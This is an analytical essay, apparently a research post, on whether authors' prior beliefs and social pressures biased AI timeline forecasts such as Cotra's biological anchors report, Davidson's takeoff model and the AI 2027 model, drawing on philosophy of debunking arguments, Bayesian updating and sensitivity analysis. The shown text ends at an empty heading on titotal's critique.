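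The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), published on the Blog of the APA. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry emphasized this when Western governments later considered similar bans. But the evidence that smoking causes cancer is overwhelming, and it would be just as strong if the Nazis had never existed.

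Boudry thinks a belief's origin is irrelevant only when there is strong independent evidence for the belief. Someone may have been drunk when they first came to believe there is no largest prime number, but this doesn't matter, because they can check the proof. Most beliefs come without a proof. People at a séance may think a spirit is moving the glass around a Ouija board, until they learn that they have been pushing it with tiny muscle movements they didn't notice. This doesn't strictly rule out ghosts, but they lose their reason for believing in one. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It explains a belief by a process that doesn't depend on whether the belief is true.

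A successful debunking argument shows that a belief came from an unreliable source, but as Klement (2002) points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, that doesn't make the belief false. A Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. To conclude from its source that a belief is probably false, one would have to show that the source is "anti-reliable", or wrong much more often than right, and few sources are.

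Suppose Cotra's median of about 2050 came entirely from a wish to sound reasonable. Her report would then give readers no reason to expect transformative AI in 2050 or in an earlier year such as 2035, and they should go back to whatever they believed before reading it. If the wish had only made an honest estimate later, readers could correct for that if they had some idea of the size of the shift.

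### Irrelevant influences

Philosophers have also asked what people should do when they discover such an influence on their own beliefs. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) starts with the case of G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961, more or less on a whim. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true by definition ("bachelors are unmarried") from those that depend on how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. A forecaster who moved to Berkeley and suspects they would expect AI later had they moved to Boston has the same problem.

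Joshua Schechter, a philosopher at Brown University, says it is natural to think that people should be less sure of a belief if an irrelevant factor helped cause it, because the belief then doesn't reflect the evidence alone. But Elga (2008) argues in *Lucky to be rational* that people should lose confidence only if the influence put them at risk of breaking their own standards of reasoning. He imagines a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough to cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can ruin people's judgement while they still feel confident. The pilot should doubt the calculation even if it happens to be correct.

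If Oxford led its students to accept weak arguments because their teachers believed them, Cohen was like the pilot. But Oxford might have taught its students different standards, which they applied perfectly. In that case, Elga thinks Cohen could reasonably conclude that he was lucky to have gone there. Any remaining unease would be the general sceptical worry that a perfectly consistent set of beliefs might still be wrong.

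By Elga's test, a forecaster in Berkeley should ask whether they accept arguments from friends that they would pick apart if a stranger made them. But his defence of the lucky scholar doesn't help the forecaster's readers. Readers who don't already share the forecaster's standards will find little reassurance in hearing that the forecaster follows those standards faithfully.

Another philosopher, Roger White, argued that cases like Cohen's are worrying only because equally capable people considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees, since a dictator might have brainwashed everyone in the same way. White also warned that if people needed independent evidence of their own reliability to believe anything, they would end up doubting everything. Vavova therefore proposes a weaker rule, that people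 should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are *mistaken*. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

She illustrates the rule with an imaginary experiment. The subjects watch a short video, then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. Afterwards they learn that, for half of them, the video contained hidden cues that made them find the data convincing. A convinced subject has a 50% chance of having seen the cues, which is a specific reason for doubt. They can't dismiss it by arguing that, because pet therapy works, they must have been in the other half. The experimenter has no such reason for doubt, knowing only that anyone might be under some hidden influence.

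A forecaster can't answer the worry that their social circle has biased them by insisting that AI really is close. Critics also can't treat a short timeline as proof of bias, and it isn't enough for them to say that someone who lives in Berkeley might be biased.

### A model as an argument and as testimony

A reader can treat a model as an argument and accept its predicted date only as far as its inputs and steps hold up, or treat it as testimony and accept the date because they trust the author's judgement. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* says that a lawyer may bring up a witness's past because it affects whether the jury should believe the witness. But someone assessing an argument can judge it on its merits, so the arguer's personal life is irrelevant.

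Most readers of a timeline report check some of its inputs and take others on trust. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, for example, gives a date of 2044. Anyone can recalculate that date using the measured halving time for algorithms instead of hers, and it makes no difference who employed her. But the training requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP rests partly on her opinion of how AI compares with brains, and a reader who keeps that number is trusting her. The author's background therefore matters only for the inputs the reader hasn't checked.

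Checking inputs one by one can still miss a bias. Suppose three of the quantities behind that requirement could each plausibly be a third as large, and an author picks the lower value every time. Each choice would look reasonable to a reviewer, but together they would cut the requirement by a factor of 27 and move the date from 2044 to about 2040. Omissions are even easier to miss. A reader could have verified every number in Cotra's report without noticing that it ignored AI's own contribution to AI research.

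### How much a biased forecast is worth

Testimony from a biased person can still be useful, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how useful. When a forecaster says that AI is coming soon, a reader should update like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the forecaster would say "soon" if AI were near, divided by the chance that they would say it if AI were not near.

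Suppose a forecaster says "soon" 80% of the time when that is true and 20% when it is false. The ratio of these rates is 4, so a reader who had given "soon" a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to even odds (50%). Now suppose people who already expect AI soon are more likely to become forecasters, so that the forecasters a reader hears from say "soon" 90% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the same reader should move only from 20% to 27%.

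| Forecaster | Says "soon" when true | Says "soon" when false | Reader's 20% after hearing "soon" | Reader's 20% after hearing "later" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Selected for expecting AI soon | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Says "soon" equally often either way | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

The last column shows that in this example, selection weakens a forecast of "soon" but not a forecast of "later". Selected forecasters are still four times as likely to say "later" when AI is not near (40%) as when it is (10%). So someone who thinks Cotra's circle leaned towards early dates should take her median in the 2050s more seriously than an early date from one of her colleagues. If Yudkowsky is right that her employer leaned towards late dates, the early date deserves more weight.

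These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The most important is how often forecasters in this network would say "soon" if AI were actually far away. If it were 40% instead of 60%, the ratio would be 2.25. At 80% it would be barely above 1, and the reader would learn almost nothing from the forecast. Readers can't multiply several forecasters' ratios unless the forecasters' opinions are independent.

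A similar calculation applies to weak arguments. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that people will produce bad arguments for any date, so a bad argument for a particular year is hardly evidence for that year. Rohin Shah agreed, but thought biological anchors had a "medium" probability of being a good general framework and so deserved more weight. He also thought that someone who starts with vague opinions can reasonably change their mind a lot in response to a rough argument, as long as it has some connection to reality.

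### Filtered evidence

A collection of sound published arguments can still mislead if the arguments on one side are missing. Suppose an honest forecaster examines ten separate trends. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to "soon" if AI is near and a 40% chance if it isn't, so each one that points to "soon" has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Six point to "soon" and four point to "later". The four "later" trends cancel four of the "soon" trends, which leaves a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5², or 2.25.

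If the forecaster publishes only the six trends, a reader who takes them at face value will calculate 1.5⁶, or about 11. An audit of the six would find no mistakes, because everything the forecaster published is true.

If readers know that the forecaster examined ten trends and published every one that pointed to "soon", they can work out that the other four pointed to "later" and get back to 2.25. Otherwise, they have to look for the missing evidence. A comment below Boudry's article describes an extreme example, in which clever people could make an equally strong case for either side but everyone making arguments is biased towards one. This bias doesn't make their arguments weaker, but the fact that the arguments exist shouldn't change anyone's mind.

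Arguments can be filtered out without anyone hiding them. If Sempere is right, the best arguments against AI risk may never have been written. Filtering can also remove arguments for early dates if people keep them confidential, as the speakers at the private talk in 2018 did.

### Whether to weigh motives at all

Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, warned in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) against dismissing a view because the people who hold it are biased. He wrote that arguments about bias "tend to be unproductive and even toxic", partly because everyone is biased all the time. For example, people could accuse him of a conservative bias just because he is a well-off straight white man.

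The timelines debate gives his warning some support, because critics have found motives for both early and late dates. Claims about motives are also hard to refute. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, a suspicious critic could have said that she would have adjusted some other input to get back to 2050. But her assumption about algorithmic progress was wrong, and Marius Hobbhahn could correct it without knowing her motives.

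But checking the inputs takes time and expertise, and a government official with one afternoon to read about AI timelines may have neither. If the official also ignores who wrote a forecast, they can only take its date on trust or disregard it. People often use a claim's origin to decide whether to believe it. Boudry gives the example of a friend who says that the CIA is tapping his phone. If you then learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you will probably stop believing him without inspecting the phone. The official could rely on someone else's audit of the forecast, but would then have to ask whether the auditor was biased.

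A suspicious origin can also be a reason to investigate. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief should worry someone but doesn't justify giving up the belief. A reader in this position with only a few hours should probably check the inputs that most affect the predicted date and depend most on the author's opinion.

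### When origin should count

An author's background should lower the weight a reader gives to a forecast if two conditions hold:

1. **The reader is relying on the author's judgement.** This covers inputs that nobody the reader trusts has checked, as well as the author's decisions about what to leave out.
2. **There is independent evidence that bias is likely.** An example would be a record of the date an author expected before building the model, followed by a series of judgement calls that all led back to it. Evidence of precautions counts the other way. Shah recalls that someone from Open Philanthropy once refused to tell him their opinion on a question, because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. He added that grantees might have done so anyway.

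A reader who knows only that the author's judgement was unreliable should widen the range of dates they consider plausible. To move the forecast date earlier or later, they also need to know the direction of the bias and have some idea of its size.

Switching to another forecaster helps only if that person is less biased. In one of Vavova's variations on Cohen's story, Harvard's leading philosopher is far more charismatic than Oxford's, so Harvard students are more likely to be swayed by their teachers' charm, and Cohen can keep his opinion. A reader who distrusts a forecaster in Berkeley gains nothing by turning to a professor whose judgement is just as distorted by the fear of sounding like a crank.

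## What the authors believed beforehand and whether it entered the numbers

Open Philanthropy's forecasters recorded little of what they expected before they built their models. The best record is a probability that Holden Karnofsky published in 2016, three years before Cotra began her report.

### Beliefs on record

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained what Open Philanthropy meant by TAI as it prepared to make AI a priority. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he was moderately confident that the chance of TAI within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%. Both numbers are minimums, so we can infer little about his median from them. Someone who gives TAI a 10% chance by 2036 might have a median of 2045 or of 2150.

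Cotra explained in her 2022 update that she had chosen 2036 as one of the dates to report because she wanted to evaluate Karnofsky's claim. Her model gave about 15%. Davidson's 2021 report, based on the track record of other technologies, gave AGI about 8% by the same year, slightly below Karnofsky's minimum of 10%. Davidson could easily have raised his estimate by two percentage points, which suggests he wasn't only trying to confirm his boss's number.

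Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's AI work, did not publish a median until 2021, when he gave TAI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he recalled having held broadly the same view for several years before that. If so, he expected TAI in about 2060 before Cotra's model gave 2052. But he relied heavily on her report for the 2021 figures, and he was recalling his earlier views in 2025.

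The preference for extrapolating computing power also came before Cotra's report. In a 2016 Open Philanthropy study of AI timelines, Luke Muehlhauser argued that long-range forecasters should predict what machines will be able to do, not how they will do it. One of his examples of a relatively easy prediction was how much computation a given sum of money would buy.

Cotra's own earlier view is harder to determine. She wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been "roughly close to my all-things-considered probabilities at the time". They could have been close because her beliefs shaped the model or because the model shaped her beliefs. She added that her probabilities had moved around a lot and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. According to a commenter on *Contradict my take*, she mentioned in footnotes to her report that advisers she respected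 expected TAI sooner.

### Short compared with whom?

Whether these beliefs count as early depends on what they are compared with. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within about 45 years. They also asked about automating every job, which sounds like nearly the same thing, but the combined answers put a 50% chance of that about 120 years away. Karnofsky thought the survey results were broadly in line with his own forecasts, though he saw signs that the researchers hadn't thought very hard about the questions.

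| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2016 (better than people at every task) | – | About 2061 |
| Eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2017 (AGI) | – | 2034, the middle of their medians |
| Cotra's model, 2020 (TAI) | 15% | 2052 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 (TAI) | At least 10% | 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 (TAI) | 35% | 2040 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 (TAI) | – | After 2070, if ever |

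The milestones differ, so small gaps between the dates mean little. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Cotra described transformative AI as making the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25, which is a different milestone from outperforming people at every task.

Still, Cotra's 2020 median was only about nine years earlier than the researchers' and much later than the Oxford institute's. It looks extreme only when compared with the superforecasters' forecasts. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with the inputs to Cotra's model, and the two differed widely on spending. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. According to a commenter on *Contradict my take*, the superforecasters expected in 2022 that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million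 in 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective counts spending among the inputs Cotra got roughly right, though a critic who treated the superforecasters as neutral would conclude that she had chosen a figure that brought TAI closer. Her reasons for choosing a number are better evidence of bias than her disagreement with outsiders, and she recorded those reasons in some detail for the input that was most wrong.

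### How Cotra set the rate of algorithmic progress

Critics noticed early that Cotra had done little research on algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that she had put most of her effort into estimating how much compute TAI would need, and relatively little into the trends used to turn that estimate into a date.

Her starting point, Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, came from just six image classifiers, released between 2012 and 2019. The two researchers trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. They also cited a similar trend in software for solving optimisation problems, where solution times on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years.

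Cotra knew of one other systematic study, a 2013 paper by Grace on six areas of computing, but chose not to examine it in detail. She relied instead on Paul Christiano's summary, which put the halving times at 13 to 36 months.

In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra gives reasons for assuming slower progress besides the narrowness of image classification. Researchers can't work directly on making TAI cheaper to train, because nobody has built it, so progress has to come indirectly from work on other systems. TAI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons are sensible and would apply whatever date she expected.

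Each anchor got its own rate, along with a limit on how much better algorithms could ever help. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* quotes the full list:

| Anchor | Time to halve the compute needed | Largest possible saving by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times |
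| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times |

Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve faster for the anchors that need more compute, which pulls the anchors' dates closer together. Her reason was that harder problems leave more room for better algorithms. This is plausible, but someone who simply distrusted extreme dates might have chosen the same pattern.

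The limits matter as much as the rates. With savings capped at 1,000 times, the medium-horizon anchor's requirement can't fall below 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which nobody could afford until about 2044 on Cotra's price and spending trends. Faster progress would reach the limit sooner without making TAI affordable any earlier. If the limit is removed and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the date moves to 2032. These dates use only the median requirement; in the full model, faster progress would still raise the chance of early dates somewhat. Hernandez and Brown had measured a rate but no limit, so the choice of limit was even less constrained by data than the choice of halving time.

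### What later measurements found

A common estimate of algorithmic progress is now threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists three estimates for language models: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, Gundlach and colleagues' threefold yearly gain, and Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because better training data, as well as better algorithms, reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates also depend on the method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed to match an existing AI model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, including improvements made after the main training run. The right number for Cotra's model is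 therefore uncertain, but all these estimates are well above her figure of about 30% a year.

Her adjustment explains only part of the gap. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time is a gain of 68% a year, so using it unchanged would still have left her far below a threefold gain, or 200%. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 30% of the error came from her adjustment and 70% from the figure she started with. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task and researchers had already found the biggest savings on it, while plenty remained to be found in frontier AI.

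### Crox's comparison

In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data in *Takeoff speeds update*. The retrospective on Astral Codex Ten uses his work to explain what went wrong with Cotra's forecast too. It puts the growth in effective compute at 10.7 times a year, compared with 3.6 times in the two models. Crox's own post gives a wider gap, about 12 times a year compared with 2.5.

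The lower figure in the retrospective may be a slip, because the same post gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical compute, before counting better algorithms. Cotra's inputs support Crox's number. In her trends after 2025, computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.32 a year, spending by 1.41 and algorithmic efficiency by about 1.32, which multiply to 2.5.

To see what the difference means for a date, suppose TAI is twelve orders of magnitude away. The wait is:

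years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Source of the figures | Wait at the assumed growth | Wait at the measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten (3.6 and 10.7 times a year) | 22 years | 12 years |
| Crox (2.5 and 12 times a year) | 30 years | 11 years |

With either pair, the error is big enough to explain most of the gap between a date in the 2050s and one in the 2030s. But Davidson's model underestimated growth in physical compute as well as in algorithms. Its settings imply that physical compute grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year and software by about 1.3, whereas Epoch measured at least 4 and about 3, respectively. Physical compute therefore accounts for nearly half of the shortfall.

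The retrospective says that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, but it omits a change Crox made to the model's compute requirement. He found that the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also cut the compute needed for AGI from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³².

This second change was mostly judgement, and Crox called it the more debatable of the two. He estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, a figure he based partly on the prices companies charged for them. He then used Davidson's guess that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes six orders of magnitude. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, and most of them assumed that growth would slow as costs rose. He was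 also writing when many people in AI had come to expect AGI within a few years, so the suspicion that Cotra fitted her inputs to the mood of 2020 could apply to his inputs too.

### Whether the answer came first

Scott Alexander concluded in the retrospective that getting one parameter wrong can ruin an otherwise good forecast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have changed something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The commenter meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit, and pointed out that Cotra later revised her forecast in the same direction as opinion around her. Cotra said this revision came largely from thinking and talking to people, not from events. The commenter also conceded that she made it before the biggest change in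 opinion, which came with ChatGPT.

Alexander replied that looking into it had made him believe this less. He wrote that Cotra had little freedom in choosing that input because she used the only study available, and that her date would still have been much too late if she had adjusted the study's figure the other way.

He was right that most of the error came from the study, but he understated how much choice Cotra had. She knew of Grace's paper, and a commenter on her 2022 update pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had themselves found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems. She also chose the limits on total savings, which no study had measured.

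The critic's answer was that the 2022 update listed about five changes that brought TAI closer, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given earlier dates all along. The main changes were:

- **A lower bar for TAI.** Cotra had pictured AI that could do nearly all remote work, especially science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since that would quickly produce AI able to do the rest.
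- **Shorter training horizons.** She no longer thought the first transformative systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which she had expected to require long and expensive training.
- **A new anchor.** She gave significant weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.
- **Feedback.** She allowed for growing investment, and for AI's own help with research, as Davidson's model does.
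- **Cheaper computation.** She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the medium-horizon example, correcting this brings the date forward by about three years.

This list shows that Cotra could have reached an earlier date in 2020, but not that she avoided one because of how it would look. According to another commenter on the update, newer data already suggested by 2022 that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. This would have been a good excuse to follow the crowd towards earlier dates, but Cotra didn't include it among her reasons, which is evidence against tuning.

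Her move from 15% to 35% for TAI by 2036 was still large for someone who had mostly been thinking and talking. It means she judged her new evidence and arguments to be about three times as likely if TAI would arrive by then as if it wouldn't. The critic found it suspicious that her opinion moved the same way as everyone else's. But if her colleagues had found good arguments, her opinion and theirs would have moved together without any social pressure.

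Cotra described pressures in both directions. A large revision might make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to change her mind too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and that belief helped justify their choice of career. She constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, and she spent little time imagining worlds where AI advanced slowly. If these pressures affected the 2020 report, they could have made its dates either too early or too late.

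### What would separate error from tuning

The critic admitted that the social-pressure explanation is worryingly hard to disprove. The final report isn't enough to settle the question, but the drafts might be. If Cotra was protecting a date, her old spreadsheets should show that each correction that moved the median was followed by another that moved it back. If she made an honest mistake, the median should have shifted as she worked without returning to the same date. Her 2022 update fits the second pattern, because she accepted a twelve-year shift in the median, but by then an earlier date was also more acceptable to the people around her.

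Future modelers could record what they expect before they start, which would make it easier to check whether those expectations influenced their numbers. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* wished that people with confidential beliefs would publish hashes of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Readers can't recover the text from the hash, but if the text is released later, they can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. Modelers could also ask other people to choose the inputs without seeing what date the model produces.

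Changing an input after seeing the result can be reasonable, but it becomes a problem when an author looks for mistakes only after getting an unwelcome date. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor partly because nobody had built TAI by 2020, which was real evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo said in the same discussion that experimenting with her spreadsheet had changed his intuitions, but that they still played a central role in his forecasts.

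Prior beliefs also enter a model most easily where data can't contradict the author. In a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of Cotra's comparisons of human inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. They are therefore weak evidence about AI in 2020. Researchers have since measured algorithmic progress and corrected her figure for it, but her estimate of AI's efficiency relative to the brain still rests largely on her judgement, so a prior belief could more easily have survived there unnoticed.

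## What the authors' sensitivity analyses show and miss

A sensitivity analysis can show how much a prior belief could distort a forecast by influencing an input. If changing a doubtful input barely moves the forecast date, it matters little why the author chose that value. How much the analysis reveals depends on what the tester changes and by how much.

### One input, all inputs or a different model

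The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their best guesses. Cotra's model shows how this can mislead. In the medium-horizon example, TAI becomes affordable in 2044. Two inputs describe algorithmic progress: how fast algorithms improve and the most they can ever reduce the computation needed, which Cotra set at a factor of 1,000. The table gives the date for each combination of her values and two alternatives.

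| Algorithmic progress | Savings capped at 1,000 times | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 2044 | 2044 |
| Requirement falls to a third every year | 2044 | 2032 |

Increasing only the rate of progress hardly changes the forecast date, because faster progress reaches the cap sooner. Removing only the cap doesn't change the date, because slow progress wouldn't have reached the cap by 2044. Changing both makes the date 12 years earlier.

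A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations, so it would find the 2032 result. It can also estimate how much each input contributes to the spread in the results, alone and in combination with others. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, has long criticised researchers for testing one input at a time. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Paola Annoni picture the possible values of ten inputs as a ten-dimensional cube, with the best guesses at its centre. One-at-a-time tests stay inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills only about 0.25% of the cube's volume. In a 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers they examined had failed to explore their inputs properly.

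Both methods keep the model's equations fixed. A structural sensitivity analysis changes them, for example by replacing a steady trend with an accelerating one. Davidson's takeoff model changed the structure of Cotra's by explicitly representing AI's growing contribution to AI research, which no setting of her inputs does.

### What Cotra and Davidson published

Cotra released her model as a spreadsheet and an adjustable notebook, with best-guess, conservative and aggressive values that she chose herself. For the cost of the largest training run in 2025, her best guess was $1 billion and her conservative value was $300 million. In the medium-horizon example, switching to the conservative value delays TAI by less than a year, because spending doubles every two years and has nearly caught up with the best-guess path by the 2040s.

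The compute requirement matters far more, since the choice of anchor alone can move the date by nearly thirty years. Replacing Cotra's distribution for the requirement with one Daniel Kokotajlo found reasonable, and changing nothing else, brings the median to about 2030. Cotra made her inputs adjustable, so critics like Kokotajlo and Marius Hobbhahn could calculate how their disagreements with her affected the forecast.

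Davidson published a table of his inputs, with ranges he chose himself around his best guesses, and Epoch AI's online tool let readers change the inputs. His comparison of three compute requirements gave dates from 2038 to 2050, but he also widened the gap between 20% and full automation as the requirement rose, so the spread in dates reflects both changes.

Epoch ran 10,000 simulations of Davidson's model as a global sensitivity analysis. The resulting dates ranged from the 2020s to after 2100, and this range is more informative than a single date. It also held up fairly well, since the late-2034 date that John Crox later got from measured growth rates is well within it. But the simulations could only cover the input ranges Davidson had supplied.

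### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of several questions about computing costs, spending and algorithms. The institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converted their answers into inputs for Cotra's model and left the rest of the model unchanged, including her distribution for the compute requirement.

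| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
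| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 7% to 32% |
| Median date for TAI | 2050 | About 2090 | About 2065 to after 2100 |

The superforecasters' figures for computation per dollar and the largest run are for 2024. To get the range of dates, the researchers set all the tested inputs first to values that favoured early TAI, then to values that favoured late TAI. They tested joint effects only at these extremes.

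A companion post by Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives a median of about 2080 instead of 2090. 2090 fits the other published results better. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35% chance by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in 2088.

Spending growth made the biggest difference. In the medium-horizon example, using the superforecasters' spending figures alone moves the date from 2044 to 2065, while using their slower fall in prices alone moves it to 2054. Making both changes moves it to 2083, eight years later than the two separate delays added together. Cotra had worked backwards from what a company might pay to build a transformative model, while many of the superforecasters started from what training runs cost at the time and multiplied by a modest amount.

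The superforecasters' spending forecasts soon proved far too low. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4's 2022 training run cost about $50 million. That was more than their median forecast for the largest run by the end of 2024, and half their median for 2030. Even their aggressive forecast for 2030 was only $250 million, a quarter of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. In their defence, they finished forecasting a month before ChatGPT came out.

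Cotra at first erred in the other direction. She had thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million one by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost only about $4.6 million. She suspected that companies had larger unreleased runs. In 2022 she became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025. Even so, her assumption of rapid growth was much closer to the truth than theirs.

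The superforecasters were also too pessimistic about the price of computation. By 2023 Epoch's estimate was 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly three times the top of their range for 2024. Part of the gap came from the tournament's question, which asked for a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. Still, this test shows that outsiders' inputs can be worse than the author's own.

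The researchers checked one conversion separately. The superforecasters had forecast progress in image recognition, and Cotra expected progress towards TAI to be slower, so the researchers lengthened the superforecasters' halving time for algorithms from 1.6 years to 2.7. The results hardly changed, but that could be because of Cotra's cap on savings, and the rate of progress might matter a lot without the cap.

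The test also left most of the superforecasters' disagreement with Cotra unexplained. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, about a tenth of the probability the model produced with their own inputs. The survey defined TAI as economic growth of more than 15% in a year, which may explain some of the gap. They may also have rejected Cotra's compute requirement, or her assumption that enough compute would lead to TAI. Someone who rejects that assumption can't express the objection by changing the price of computation.

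### How the *AI 2027* timeline model works

The *AI 2027* team chose the scenario's date before they finished the timeline model. They based it on one author's median forecast, which drew on general arguments and a crude early version of the calculation. They then worked on the story and the model at the same time, revising both. The published model forecasts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any of the company's coding tasks as well as its best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

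The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time instead of 50%. That horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025, and the authors estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland put the horizon a superhuman coder would need at ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

The authors gave 40% to 45% of the weight to a constant doubling time and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for n doublings is then:

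months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The curve therefore goes through infinitely many doublings in less than four years.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait with a constant doubling time | Wait on the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
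| Infinite | Infinite | Forever | 45 months |

Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 on the superexponential curve. How much the required horizon matters in a sensitivity analysis therefore depends on which curve the tester assumes.

The model then shortens these waits to account for AI speeding up the research. It starts with AI making progress 1.1 times as fast and increases this multiplier as AI gets closer to being a superhuman coder. It then adds some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. The model repeats this calculation many times with different random inputs.

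### titotal's critique

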